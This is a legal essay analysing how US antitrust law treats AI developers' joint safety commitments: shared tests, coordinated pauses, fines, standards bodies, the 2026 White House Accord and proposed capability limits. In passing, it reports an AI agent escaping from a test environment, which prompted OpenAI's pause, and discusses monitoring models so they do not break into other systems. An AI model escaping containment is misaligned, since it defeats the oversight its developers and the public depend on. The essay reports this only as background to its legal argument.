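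Stevens assumed that buyers will choose safer products. That explains how competition protects buyers, but not how it protects other people, such as someone under a bridge. A developer could reasonably ask a court to limit the 1978 ruling to dangers that buyers have reason to avoid. But Stevens did not make the ruling depend on buyers choosing safer products in every market. He said that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry that wanted different treatment should ask Congress for it. He pointed out that farm cooperatives, insurers, railroads, trucking companies and newspapers had all obtained exemptions.

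There are practical reasons to leave this decision to legislators. A judge would have to decide how large a price increase is worth a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, using evidence from companies that might profit from the restraint. Antitrust agencies have no special skill in weighing these either, as one member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel objected. Legislators can hear from the public, set conditions and change them later.

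The case of the Washington lawyers suggests that courts would not excuse a restraint on the ground that Congress may do nothing until it is too late. The Supreme Court assumed that the lawyers would have got nothing without their boycott and condemned it anyway. The rule at least stops companies with a weaker case from declaring an emergency whenever competition becomes expensive.

Harm to outsiders can still count indirectly if it becomes expensive for buyers. A bank that could be liable for damage its AI agent causes to strangers will value a common test that shows how the agent behaves. Sellers worry about liability too. In a footnote to the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld marketing limits that protected the public from harm or the seller from product liability, provided the limits had no anticompetitive effect. Its main example involved one manufacturer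 of hair products and its distributors, so the footnote offers less support for rivals acting together.

### When the sanction is stricter than it needs to be

Developers who prove that their standard helps customers can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less restrictive way to enforce it.

A less restrictive alternative has to be a real improvement. The Supreme Court agreed with the NCAA that it should not have to prove its rules were the least restrictive possible, but found that the trial judge had not required this. The judge had struck down only rules that were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". The ban on paying for an athlete's graduate degree, for example, added nothing to the one benefit the NCAA had proved, because colleges could make such payments without making college sports look professional.

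By the same reasoning, a court could judge a safety test separately from its penalty. If the court accepts that the four developers' test for data leaks helps hospitals choose a model, a plaintiff could still argue that publishing the name of any developer that skips the test would give hospitals all the information they need. On that view, the $50 million fine adds nothing for customers and only prevents a developer from offering a cheaper, untested model to people who want one.

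The developers would have to explain what the fine accomplishes that publicity cannot. They might show that a company could secretly skip part of the test and still claim to have passed. A fine for false claims would then protect the information customers rely on. The developers might also have evidence that milder measures had failed, such as the companies' patchy record on the 2023 White House pledges. A plaintiff would answer that gaps in the public evidence do not prove that any customer bought a worse product.

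A penalty based on what a company saved by cheating is also easier to justify than a flat $50 million fine, which Google could pay but a start-up might not survive. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulatory organizations for AI, recommends due process protections and transparent procedures. A hearing would help the developers show that they penalize only real violations, but it would not justify a penalty that is far too large.

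Cutting off a company's computing power would be the hardest sanction to defend. It would take the model away from every customer, including those who had read the failed test results and decided the model was good enough for their purposes. The developers enforcing the standard would have to explain why a public warning was not enough, which the AMA could not do even with a defense designed for doctors.

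## What government authority can add

Justice Stevens advised industries that want different treatment under antitrust law to ask Congress for it. AI companies have asked, but Congress is slow, and in the meantime they have signed a safety document at the White House. The president's approval is easier to get than a statute, but it gives them much less protection in court.

### Encouragement without immunity

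By the early 1930s, new oil discoveries in Texas had flooded the market, and small refiners were dumping gasoline at very low prices. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of fair competition and exempted conduct under codes the president approved from the antitrust laws. Harold Ickes, who administered the oil code, asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, to lead the industry's efforts against price wars.

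By the spring of 1935, the major oil companies were buying surplus gasoline themselves. Each took on one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners", and bought the gasoline they couldn't sell so that it would not pull down the market price. The companies kept buying after the Supreme Court struck down the code system that May.

The Justice Department prosecuted the oil companies over their gasoline-buying programs, and the companies answered that federal officials had known about the programs and approved of them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Justice Douglas wrote that it made no difference whether government employees had "winked at" the programs, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies had not done so. Otherwise, he wrote, "virtual volunteers" would be deciding national policy.

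Under the ruling, an official's encouragement does not make an agreement illegal. A lawful agreement needs no immunity, and encouragement can help defendants show that they acted independently. If the White House asks four developers to run the same test and all four start within a month, each can say that it was responding to the White House and not to the others. In a criminal case, a company might also argue that the government cannot fairly punish it for relying on an official's assurance. Neither argument helps much when a customer sues for damages over an agreement the companies admit making.

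### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

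One of the document's two pages holds the signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. In the first, each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. The other three are the internal team, outside auditor and board committee for which the signatories later set dates. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

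Most of the monitoring takes place inside each company, and no signatory has a right to inspect another. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These officials can embarrass a company that ignores the Accord, but the Accord imposes no legal duties that they could enforce.

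Neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues mention an antitrust clause. Such a clause would have added only limited protection, because a president can influence what the Justice Department does but cannot suspend the Sherman Act or stop others from suing under it. The companies' strongest reassurance is practical, since this administration would find it awkward to sue them for holding meetings that the president asked them to hold. State attorneys general and customers would not face that awkwardness, and a later administration might not either.

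The companies probably need no antitrust protection for the four layers. Their joint signature is good evidence of an agreement, but an agreement to have an auditor hardly restrains anyone, and the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The accord also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which the companies' lawyers could cite in their defense.

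The regular meetings carry more risk. If the six moved from discussing how to test models for hacking skill to discussing how long each would hold back its next release, the Accord would give them no defense for the second discussion. They would struggle even to argue that the president had encouraged a joint delay, since he promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology's growth. OpenAI needed nobody's permission when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But if the six agreed that all of them would stop whenever one did, they would need something much stronger than the Accord.

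Supporters and critics of the Accord mostly argue about whether self-policing works. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Accord allows for Pascal's approach, since its text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

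### Guidelines and letters

The table lists the formal instruments from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | Does it stop private suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Any collaboration that fits their terms | Nobody, though judges may find them persuasive | No |
| Business review letter | One proposed plan | Nobody; it records the Justice Department's present intention | No |
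| FTC advisory opinion | One proposed plan | The FTC in part, if the commissioners issued it | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, production and testing; the work of standards bodies | Courts | No, but it can limit plaintiffs to their actual losses |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Agreements the government sponsors for national defense | Courts, and companies that choose to join | It gives a defense to companies that follow the rules |
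| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress specifies | Courts and agencies | Usually, within its terms |
| Legal mandate | Conduct the law requires | Every company the law covers | Generally, because obeying a law is not an agreement |

The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 dated from 2000. They had a safety zone for joint research, in addition to the safety zone for firms with no more than 20% of a market. The research zone applied if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work, so it might have covered a safety project run by two or three AI developers, even very large ones. Neither zone applied to agreements that courts condemn per se, so an agreement to delay releases would not have been covered. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw the guidelines, and Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against.

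The 2026 inquiry into new guidelines, to which the Mercatus Center and ICLE responded, gives the agencies a chance to address AI. The agencies could usefully state that rivals may agree on a disclosure format, and explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. But the companies could not rely on such a statement for a ten-year contract, because new officials can withdraw it as easily as the last ones withdrew earlier guidance.

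A business review letter is more specific, because it responds to one plan that the companies have not yet carried out. The Justice Department normally publishes the request along with its reply, so the plan becomes public. In 2000 the department gave a favorable letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to share information about cyberattacks and had promised to keep prices and purchasing out of the exchange. AI developers that wanted to share warnings about stolen model weights could request a similar letter.

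The department can change its position. In a 2015 letter, it told the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, that it did not intend to challenge the association's new patent rules. In 2020, under different leadership, it sent a second letter that criticized how people had been using the first and asked the IEEE to reconsider the rules. The position changed because the new officials held a different view of patents, not because the IEEE had broken any promise.

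The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly, but when the commissioners themselves issue one, the FTC also promises not to act against a company for what it did in good faith before they withdrew the opinion. This promise applies only if the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told. The FTC's staff can also give advice, but the commissioners can still sue. Neither kind of advice prevents private plaintiffs from suing.

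### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act binds courts, which must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004. If a venture's members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of three times as much. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may also have to pay the defendants' legal fees. These rules also apply to similar claims under state law.

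If the four developers built a shared laboratory to design tests for dangerous biological knowledge, the statute would fit that work well because it covers experiments, the development of testing techniques and the exchange of research results.

The statute's protection mostly does not cover enforcement. It excludes agreements that restrict or require the marketing or distribution of a member's products, with narrow exceptions for what the venture itself produces. It also excludes agreements that limit a member's other research, unless the limit is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets that members have contributed. A rule that no member may release a model without passing the test probably falls under the first exclusion, and a promise to stop training new models probably falls under the second. The exclusions do not make either agreement illegal, but they leave the developers exposed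 to treble damages, as they would be without the statute.

The provisions on standards bodies cover certification as well as the writing of standards, so they would help an organization that checks compliance. But they apply to voluntary consensus standards, and a plaintiff would argue that a standard backed by a $50 million fine is not voluntary. They also protect the body but not the companies in it.

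### Agreements for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, comes closer to what the companies want. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, the government can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks might qualify.

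The government announces the drafting meetings, an official chairs them, and someone keeps a transcript. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years unless officials renew it. Companies that follow its terms have a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including private suits and similar claims under state law. They lose that defense if the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

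The government has used section 708 mainly to organize supplies. Shipping companies have agreed to provide vessels in wartime, and in August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set up an agreement that let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of masks, drugs and other medical goods during the pandemic. These agreements were meant to increase supply. An agreement to slow down AI would restrict it, although the idea of national defense doesn't obviously exclude such an agreement. Fines between members would also be new, and companies would want the agreement to state them expressly because the antitrust defense covers only what the agreement authorizes.

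The larger obstacle in 2026 is political. Officials would have to find that AI threatens national defense and that competitors should jointly hold it back. An administration that sees speed as the way to win a race with China is unlikely to make the second finding for a general slowdown, but it might for a narrower agreement, such as a shared rule on who gets early access to models that can attack power grids.

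### Exemptions from Congress

Congress can exempt almost anything from the antitrust laws, but courts read exemptions narrowly, so the wording matters. In 2006, Congress passed a limited exemption for companies developing drugs and vaccines against pandemics and bioterrorism. The companies could discuss their plans at meetings that the health department called, and could carry out an agreement if the attorney general approved it. The exemption for each agreement lasted at most three years unless renewed.

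Since 1945, insurers have been exempt from federal antitrust law for business that the states regulate, but the exemption doesn't cover any agreement to "boycott, coerce, or intimidate". A similar exemption for AI, with the same exclusion, would let developers penalize one another for skipping a test but leave them exposed to antitrust liability if they pressed cloud companies to cut off a start-up. It seems sensible to treat enforcement that members accept differently from enforcement against outsiders.

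The AI companies have not publicly settled on how broad an exemption they want, although their slowdown proposals depend on collaboration, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Amodei has since proposed principles for AI legislation. The senators tried to use the defense bill to create an exemption, but none had become law by early December. Until one does, the developers cannot treat a request for one as permission to collaborate.

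### Obeying a law

A company that does what a statute requires is not conspiring with the other companies that do the same. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent limits amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the limits alone. The landlords did not become parties to an agreement by obeying the same ceiling.

The result changes if the law lets competitors set the important terms. New York once required liquor stores to charge at least 12% more than a price that wholesalers chose and posted. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1987 because the state was enforcing private pricing decisions without supervising them. A state that ordered every AI developer to pause for as long as an industry consortium recommended would have a similar problem. States can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only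 if they clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies. In 2015 the Court refused that shield even to an official North Carolina licensing board, because practicing dentists controlled it and the state did not supervise its campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening providers.

Congress has more freedom, but the Constitution limits it too. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for everyone else. The Court objected in particular to giving that power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors.

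California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though that is a small sum to the companies the law covers. Because each company writes its own framework and the state imposes the penalty, developers don't have to negotiate an agreement with rivals that could raise antitrust concerns. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the way California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

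Competitors may also lobby together for a mandate. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads could jointly campaign for laws that hurt truckers, even if they intended the harm. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore draft a bill requiring everyone to pause after a failed test and lobby for it together, but they could not agree to carry out the pause themselves while they waited for the vote.

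### Self-regulation under supervision

A body that companies run and public officials oversee is a middle ground between a private agreement and government rules. Stock exchanges are the oldest important example, and *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned an exchange that treated an outsider badly.

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They relied on direct telephone lines to member firms for quick quotations. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning and refused to tell him why when he asked. He sued under the Sherman Act.

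The Supreme Court said that ordinary companies could not lawfully have done this. The exchange was different because a 1934 statute required it to police its members, and some of that work would inevitably restrain competition. But the Court would set antitrust law aside only as far as necessary to make the statute work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power at the time to review a decision like the one against Silver, so only an antitrust court could catch an abuse. The exchange lost because no policy of the statute required it to act in secret.

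Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the exchange won a case about its fixed commissions, even though they looked like plain price fixing. This time the SEC had direct authority over the practice and had been actively reviewing it. The two cases suggest that an AI standards body would get more protection from an agency that examined its decisions than from its own fair procedures. Fair procedures still help, because an agency or a court needs a record to review.

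FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, has a complete version of this structure. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong to it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a little more than the fine in the four developers' contract. But the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them, and a punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Courts have generally held that people cannot sue FINRA for damages over its regulatory work.

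Even FINRA has run into the constitutional limit. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably show that a private body may not put a firm out of business without a government decision first. An AI authority that could stop a company from releasing models should expect the same challenge.

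The electricity industry may be the better model, because it started with voluntary standards. Utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout in the Northeast. NERC wrote rules for keeping the grid stable but could not punish anyone for ignoring them. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that some of the companies involved had violated NERC's rules. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards mandatory.

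NERC still drafts the standards, with extensive help from utility engineers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each standard before it becomes binding, and FERC can send a draft back or order NERC to address a neglected danger. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day, and FERC can review them. The statute also requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates. A utility that follows the rules is obeying federal law, so it has little reason to fear an antitrust suit for doing so.

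The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning would have FINRA's general form, but no government agency like the SEC would oversee it. If it fined members or shut out companies that refused to join, it would be using a regulator's powers while antitrust law still treated it as a trade association.

### Keeping the door open to newcomers

Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry is at least as serious for a supervised body as for a private one, because a start-up can decline to join a private body but cannot opt out of a rule that has the force of law. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Small brokers blame the cost of compliance for part of that decline, though a financial crisis and cheap online trading also contributed substantially. Antitrust exemptions also tend to last long after anyone has checked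 whether they are still useful. Congress took more than 75 years to withdraw most of the 1945 insurance exemption from health insurers.

In 2007, the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created to review antitrust law, recommended that Congress grant exemptions rarely and only after asking whether the companies could reach the same goal in a less harmful way. It also recommended that each new exemption have an expiry date and that the FTC report on the exemption's effects before Congress decides whether to renew it.

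Felstead and ICLE propose two conditions for AI, a narrow scope and open participation. But open participation does not help a company that cannot afford to comply. SB 53 addresses this by placing most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The threshold protects small competitors but leaves a gap, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

Control over writing a safety standard may matter more than which companies must follow it. If four large developers hold most of the seats on the standards body, they can choose tests that suit their own hardware and still meet every formal requirement of openness. An independent board would help, as would a right for outsiders to appeal to a public agency. The agency would need its own engineers, because officials who rely on the developers to explain a test cannot easily tell when it is a barrier to competitors.

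All of this takes time, and developers release new models every few months. But the agencies have moved quickly before. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer companies' questions about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Those answers did not stop private suits either.

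## What the law means for binding AI commitments

Most proposals for binding AI companies ask them to wait before they release a model or before they train the next one. A hypothetical case can show how each added promise changes the legal risk. Suppose four developers each have 10 million American chatbot subscribers paying $20 a month, and together they hold 80% of the market. A fifth developer has the remaining 10 million subscribers and refuses to join any agreement. The four are considering a published test for dangerous capabilities. The test takes 60 days, and a developer would run it after training a model and before releasing it.

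### From separate adoption to a boycott

If each of the four companies decides alone to run the test, a plaintiff can show only that they behave alike, and Section 1 does not apply without an agreement. The Baltimore cinema case is the closest precedent, because each distributor there had its own reason to withhold its films. But if one company's engineers could finish the test in 20 days and the company still held its model back for 60, a plaintiff could argue that the extra 40 days suggest an agreement.

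A mutual promise assures each developer that the other three will wait too, and it is an agreement even if nobody signs anything. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a promise to test, as courts did to the egg farmers' certification program, but the developers' combined 80% market share would make it easy to argue that they have market power. Much would depend on whether they had promised to test or to wait. If the test takes 20 days and the contract requires a 60-day wait, the first 20 days look like quality control, but a court might consider the per se rule for the other 40, which look like an agreement not to sell.

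Developers could agree to fines for breaking the promise. The *Allied Tube* footnote calls for stricter scrutiny of efforts to enforce a standard, but a court would most likely still apply the rule of reason and ask whether a milder penalty would have worked. The developers would also have trouble choosing the amount. Suppose one of them expects an early launch to win 500,000 extra subscribers for a year. Those subscribers would pay it $120 million, so a $50 million fine would not deter it unless serving them cost more than $70 million. An effective fine would have to be based on what a developer gains by launching before its rivals, which is also how a cartel would set its fines.

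Next, suppose the four also run a body that circulates warnings about stolen model weights and new methods of attack, and that they expel any member that skips the test, cutting it off from warnings it may need. Under *Northwest Wholesale*, the rule of reason applies unless the group has market power or exclusive control of something essential to competition. The four would struggle to deny having market power, so they would argue that a developer can get similar warnings from security firms or the government. Expulsion also works against safety, because a developer that misses a warning becomes easier to attack, which harms its users too. A plaintiff would point out that the group could have suspended the member's vote and kept sending it the warnings.

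Finally, the four tell the large cloud companies that they will take their business elsewhere unless those companies stop renting chips to the fifth developer. This step punishes a company that promised nothing by cutting it off from suppliers it cannot easily replace. *Radiant Burners* and *Fashion Originators' Guild* are the closest precedents. *NYNEX* would not help the four, because they compete directly with one another and with their target. This is the step a court is most likely to condemn per se. The developers could say that the test helps buyers compare models, but it is hard to see how buyers gain from losing the fifth developer's model.

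### What a lost case could cost

The four developers' subscribers pay $1.6 billion over 60 days. If an unlawful agreement kept better models from them during that time, they paid full price for something worth less, and a court would have to estimate the difference. The table shows the result for one delayed release by each developer.

| Assumed loss of value | Loss per subscriber | Loss for 40 million subscribers | Treble damages |
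|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.40 | $16 million | $48 million |
| 5% | $2 | $80 million | $240 million |
| 10% | $4 | $160 million | $480 million |

Two releases a year would double these amounts. The developers would also owe the subscribers' legal fees. If each developer would have spent 20 days testing anyway, only the other 40 days count, and the middle figure falls to $160 million.

No one knows the right percentage, but a plaintiff's economist could argue that 60 days is a long time in this market. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles about every four months. On that trend, the best models could handle tasks about 40% longer after 60 days. The defense would reply that a subscriber who mostly wants help with emails would barely notice the difference.

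As in the egg case, each developer would be liable for the whole amount, and it could not count on the others to share it. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not entitle a company that pays damages to contribution from its co-conspirators. In the middle row, a developer whose own customers lost $20 million could therefore owe $240 million. A court would treble the damages before subtracting what the others had paid to settle, so the last company to settle takes the greatest risk. A cautious general counsel might reject the agreement because of this risk alone, even if it is probably lawful.

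The fifth developer would be a more dangerous plaintiff than the subscribers. If it lost a million subscribers for a year because of the cloud boycott, its revenue would fall by $240 million. At a profit margin of 25%, that is $60 million in lost profit, or $180 million after trebling. It could prove much of this with its accounts and the letters canceling its cloud contracts, whereas the subscribers, like the plaintiffs in *Buist*, would have to estimate the value of a chatbot that nobody had released.

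### One auditor and four contracts

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme goes further than a 60-day test, because when one developer's model fails, the others also stop work. Suppose the first developer's model turns out to contain too much information about biological weapons. That developer stops work on it, and the other three learn of the failure and stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

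In the voluntary version, each of the three competitors decides for itself whether to stop, and Felstead sees little legal risk. The first developer should still announce its failure publicly. If it phoned them instead and all three then paused, a plaintiff would have good evidence that the companies had exchanged assurances.

A contractual pause is much riskier, because it has the form of an output limit and a court may apply the per se rule. It also has no fixed end, so the developers could not estimate their possible damages as they could for a 60-day test. A legal requirement to pause would remove nearly all of this risk, because each developer would be obeying the government, as the landlords in Berkeley did.

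The version with a common auditor is harder to classify. Each developer signs a contract with the auditor but none with a competitor. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the auditor as the hub and the developers as spokes. In the guitar case, the Ninth Circuit said such an arrangement is a single conspiracy only if the wheel has a rim, meaning an agreement among the spokes. Without a rim, a court judges each contract separately, usually under the rule of reason.

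Competitors that each sign a separate contract with the same company can still be found to have agreed with one another, as Apple's e-books case shows. In 2010 Apple signed similar contracts with five large publishers for its new e-book store. The contracts made commercial sense for a publisher only if other publishers joined it in making Amazon give up its $9.99 price for bestsellers, and Apple kept the publishers informed of how many others were signing. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among the publishers.

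A court could find the rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves, more easily in the pausing contracts than in Apple's. A developer would accept a duty to stop when a competitor's model fails mainly because the competitor accepts the same duty. If the contracts took effect only once all four developers had signed, each would in effect be exchanging its promise for the other three's. The auditor could also be a defendant, as Apple was, so a non-profit evaluator that could not survive a $240 million judgment might well turn down the job.

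The developers could remove the rim, meaning the agreement among themselves, if each hired the auditor on its own terms and stayed bound regardless of what the others did. The auditor could stop only the developer whose model had failed, and it would publish the failure so the others could decide for themselves how to respond. This arrangement is much safer legally, but it gives up the main benefit of the scheme, because another developer could keep training a model with the same dangerous capability.

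### What Anthropic can do alone

The first step of Amodei's September plan is the easiest under antitrust law. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and called on governments to require the same of other developers. The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, requires competitors to take part. The third requires agreements between governments, including authoritarian ones.

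Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the evaluators had begun work. The White House Accord had already called for similar steps across the industry. The essay also proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better AI models), and the overall pace of frontier development.

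The speed limit is the most specific of these. It would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day wait would gain 84 days over six generations of models. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Antitrust law doesn't affect this dispute, since Anthropic is free to stop on its own.

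Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an article in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Neither this delay nor the 14-day wait involves an agreement with a competitor. Unlike the 60-day test in the example, neither keeps a finished model from subscribers. If four developers agreed to do the same, a plaintiff would have to show that slower research had later harmed customers.

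The gap between 14 days and 60 could become evidence of an agreement. Suppose three competitors adopt 60-day waits next spring, and Anthropic matches them although Congress has passed no law requiring it. A plaintiff would argue that 14 days was as long as Anthropic thought it could wait alone, and that only an assurance from its competitors explains the other 46. Anthropic would want records showing a different reason for the longer wait, such as an alarming test result.

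Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Anthropic could cite this to argue that caution benefits a company even when it acts alone. But investors may have expected competitors to slow down too, in which case the rise would be better evidence for the plaintiff.

A statute would protect the developers only as far as its terms went. If Congress required a 60-day wait and the four developers privately agreed on 90, their agreement on the last 30 days would have no more antitrust protection than it would today. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under that approach, California could require the extra 30 days, and the developers would not need to agree on them.

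### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's reply

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles under which the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not specify where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

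Those gaps leave a plaintiff with little to attack, but filling them could make the proposal much riskier than the 60-day test. Suppose the four developers agree that none will train a model beyond a certain level until monitoring improves. OpenAI would measure that level mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman call the "closest approximation of model IQ". A plaintiff would cite that phrase to show that the contract is an agreement among competitors to limit the quality of their products. Under the 1978 engineers' case, the developers could not defend the limit by arguing that better products are too dangerous. They would do better to argue that customers want models that people can monitor, and to show that the limit ends as soon as monitoring works.

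Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They add that OpenAI's pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has therefore shown that it will sometimes stop alone, but it has also admitted that stopping harms its competitive position. If several developers later paused together, a plaintiff would use that admission to argue that none would have done so without assurances from the others.

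On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to an earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on which Altman and Brockman had built. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt "individually", although the limits would be "common". Both words can be accurate if, for example, OpenAI publishes a limit and Anthropic later chooses the same one for reasons set out in its own records. But if the two companies negotiate the limit first, calling their decisions individual will not help them.

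Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and expressed eagerness to collaborate on shared measures, which is much less than accepting a limit. Competitors can usually agree on how to measure something, just as they can agree on a common disclosure format, as long as each remains free to decide how to respond to the result.

Publishing the figures carries some antitrust risk, because a developer that can see its competitors slowing down has less reason to hurry. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Courts generally treat public data more leniently than private exchanges, because customers can use public data too, and they treat past results more leniently than future plans. The four developers should therefore publish scores for finished models and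 keep forecasts private.

Perplexity would also be an awkward basis for fines. Pachocki concedes that the metric is hard to compare between companies. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code. A developer facing a $50 million fine would surely dispute the measurement.

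Kaplan raises a different problem, which is that the measure reflects only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on a broader index of capability. Lorica also relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

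In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models (range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

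Both sides could use that estimate in court. The developers would argue that the restraint is mild because they still compete on everything except pretraining. The plaintiff would argue that the restraint denies customers better models while much of the danger keeps growing. I find the plaintiff's argument stronger if the limit also pushes developers towards a riskier way of training.

### Substitutes for punishing one another

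Instead of agreeing on collective sanctions, each of the four developers could bind itself to someone who is not a competitor. The simplest way is a promise to the public. If a developer announces that it will release no model before the test is complete, and then releases one early, the FTC or a state attorney general can pursue it for deception. If its shares are publicly traded, investors may also be able to sue. But a developer that announces in March that it will stop testing in April has probably deceived nobody.

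A developer could make its promise harder to abandon by depositing $50 million with an independent trustee, who would give the money to an unconnected charity if the developer released a model early. The deposit does not create an agreement with a competitor as long as the developer chooses the terms itself and does not wait for the others to make matching deposits. The deposit would have no effect on the fifth developer, which has promised nothing.

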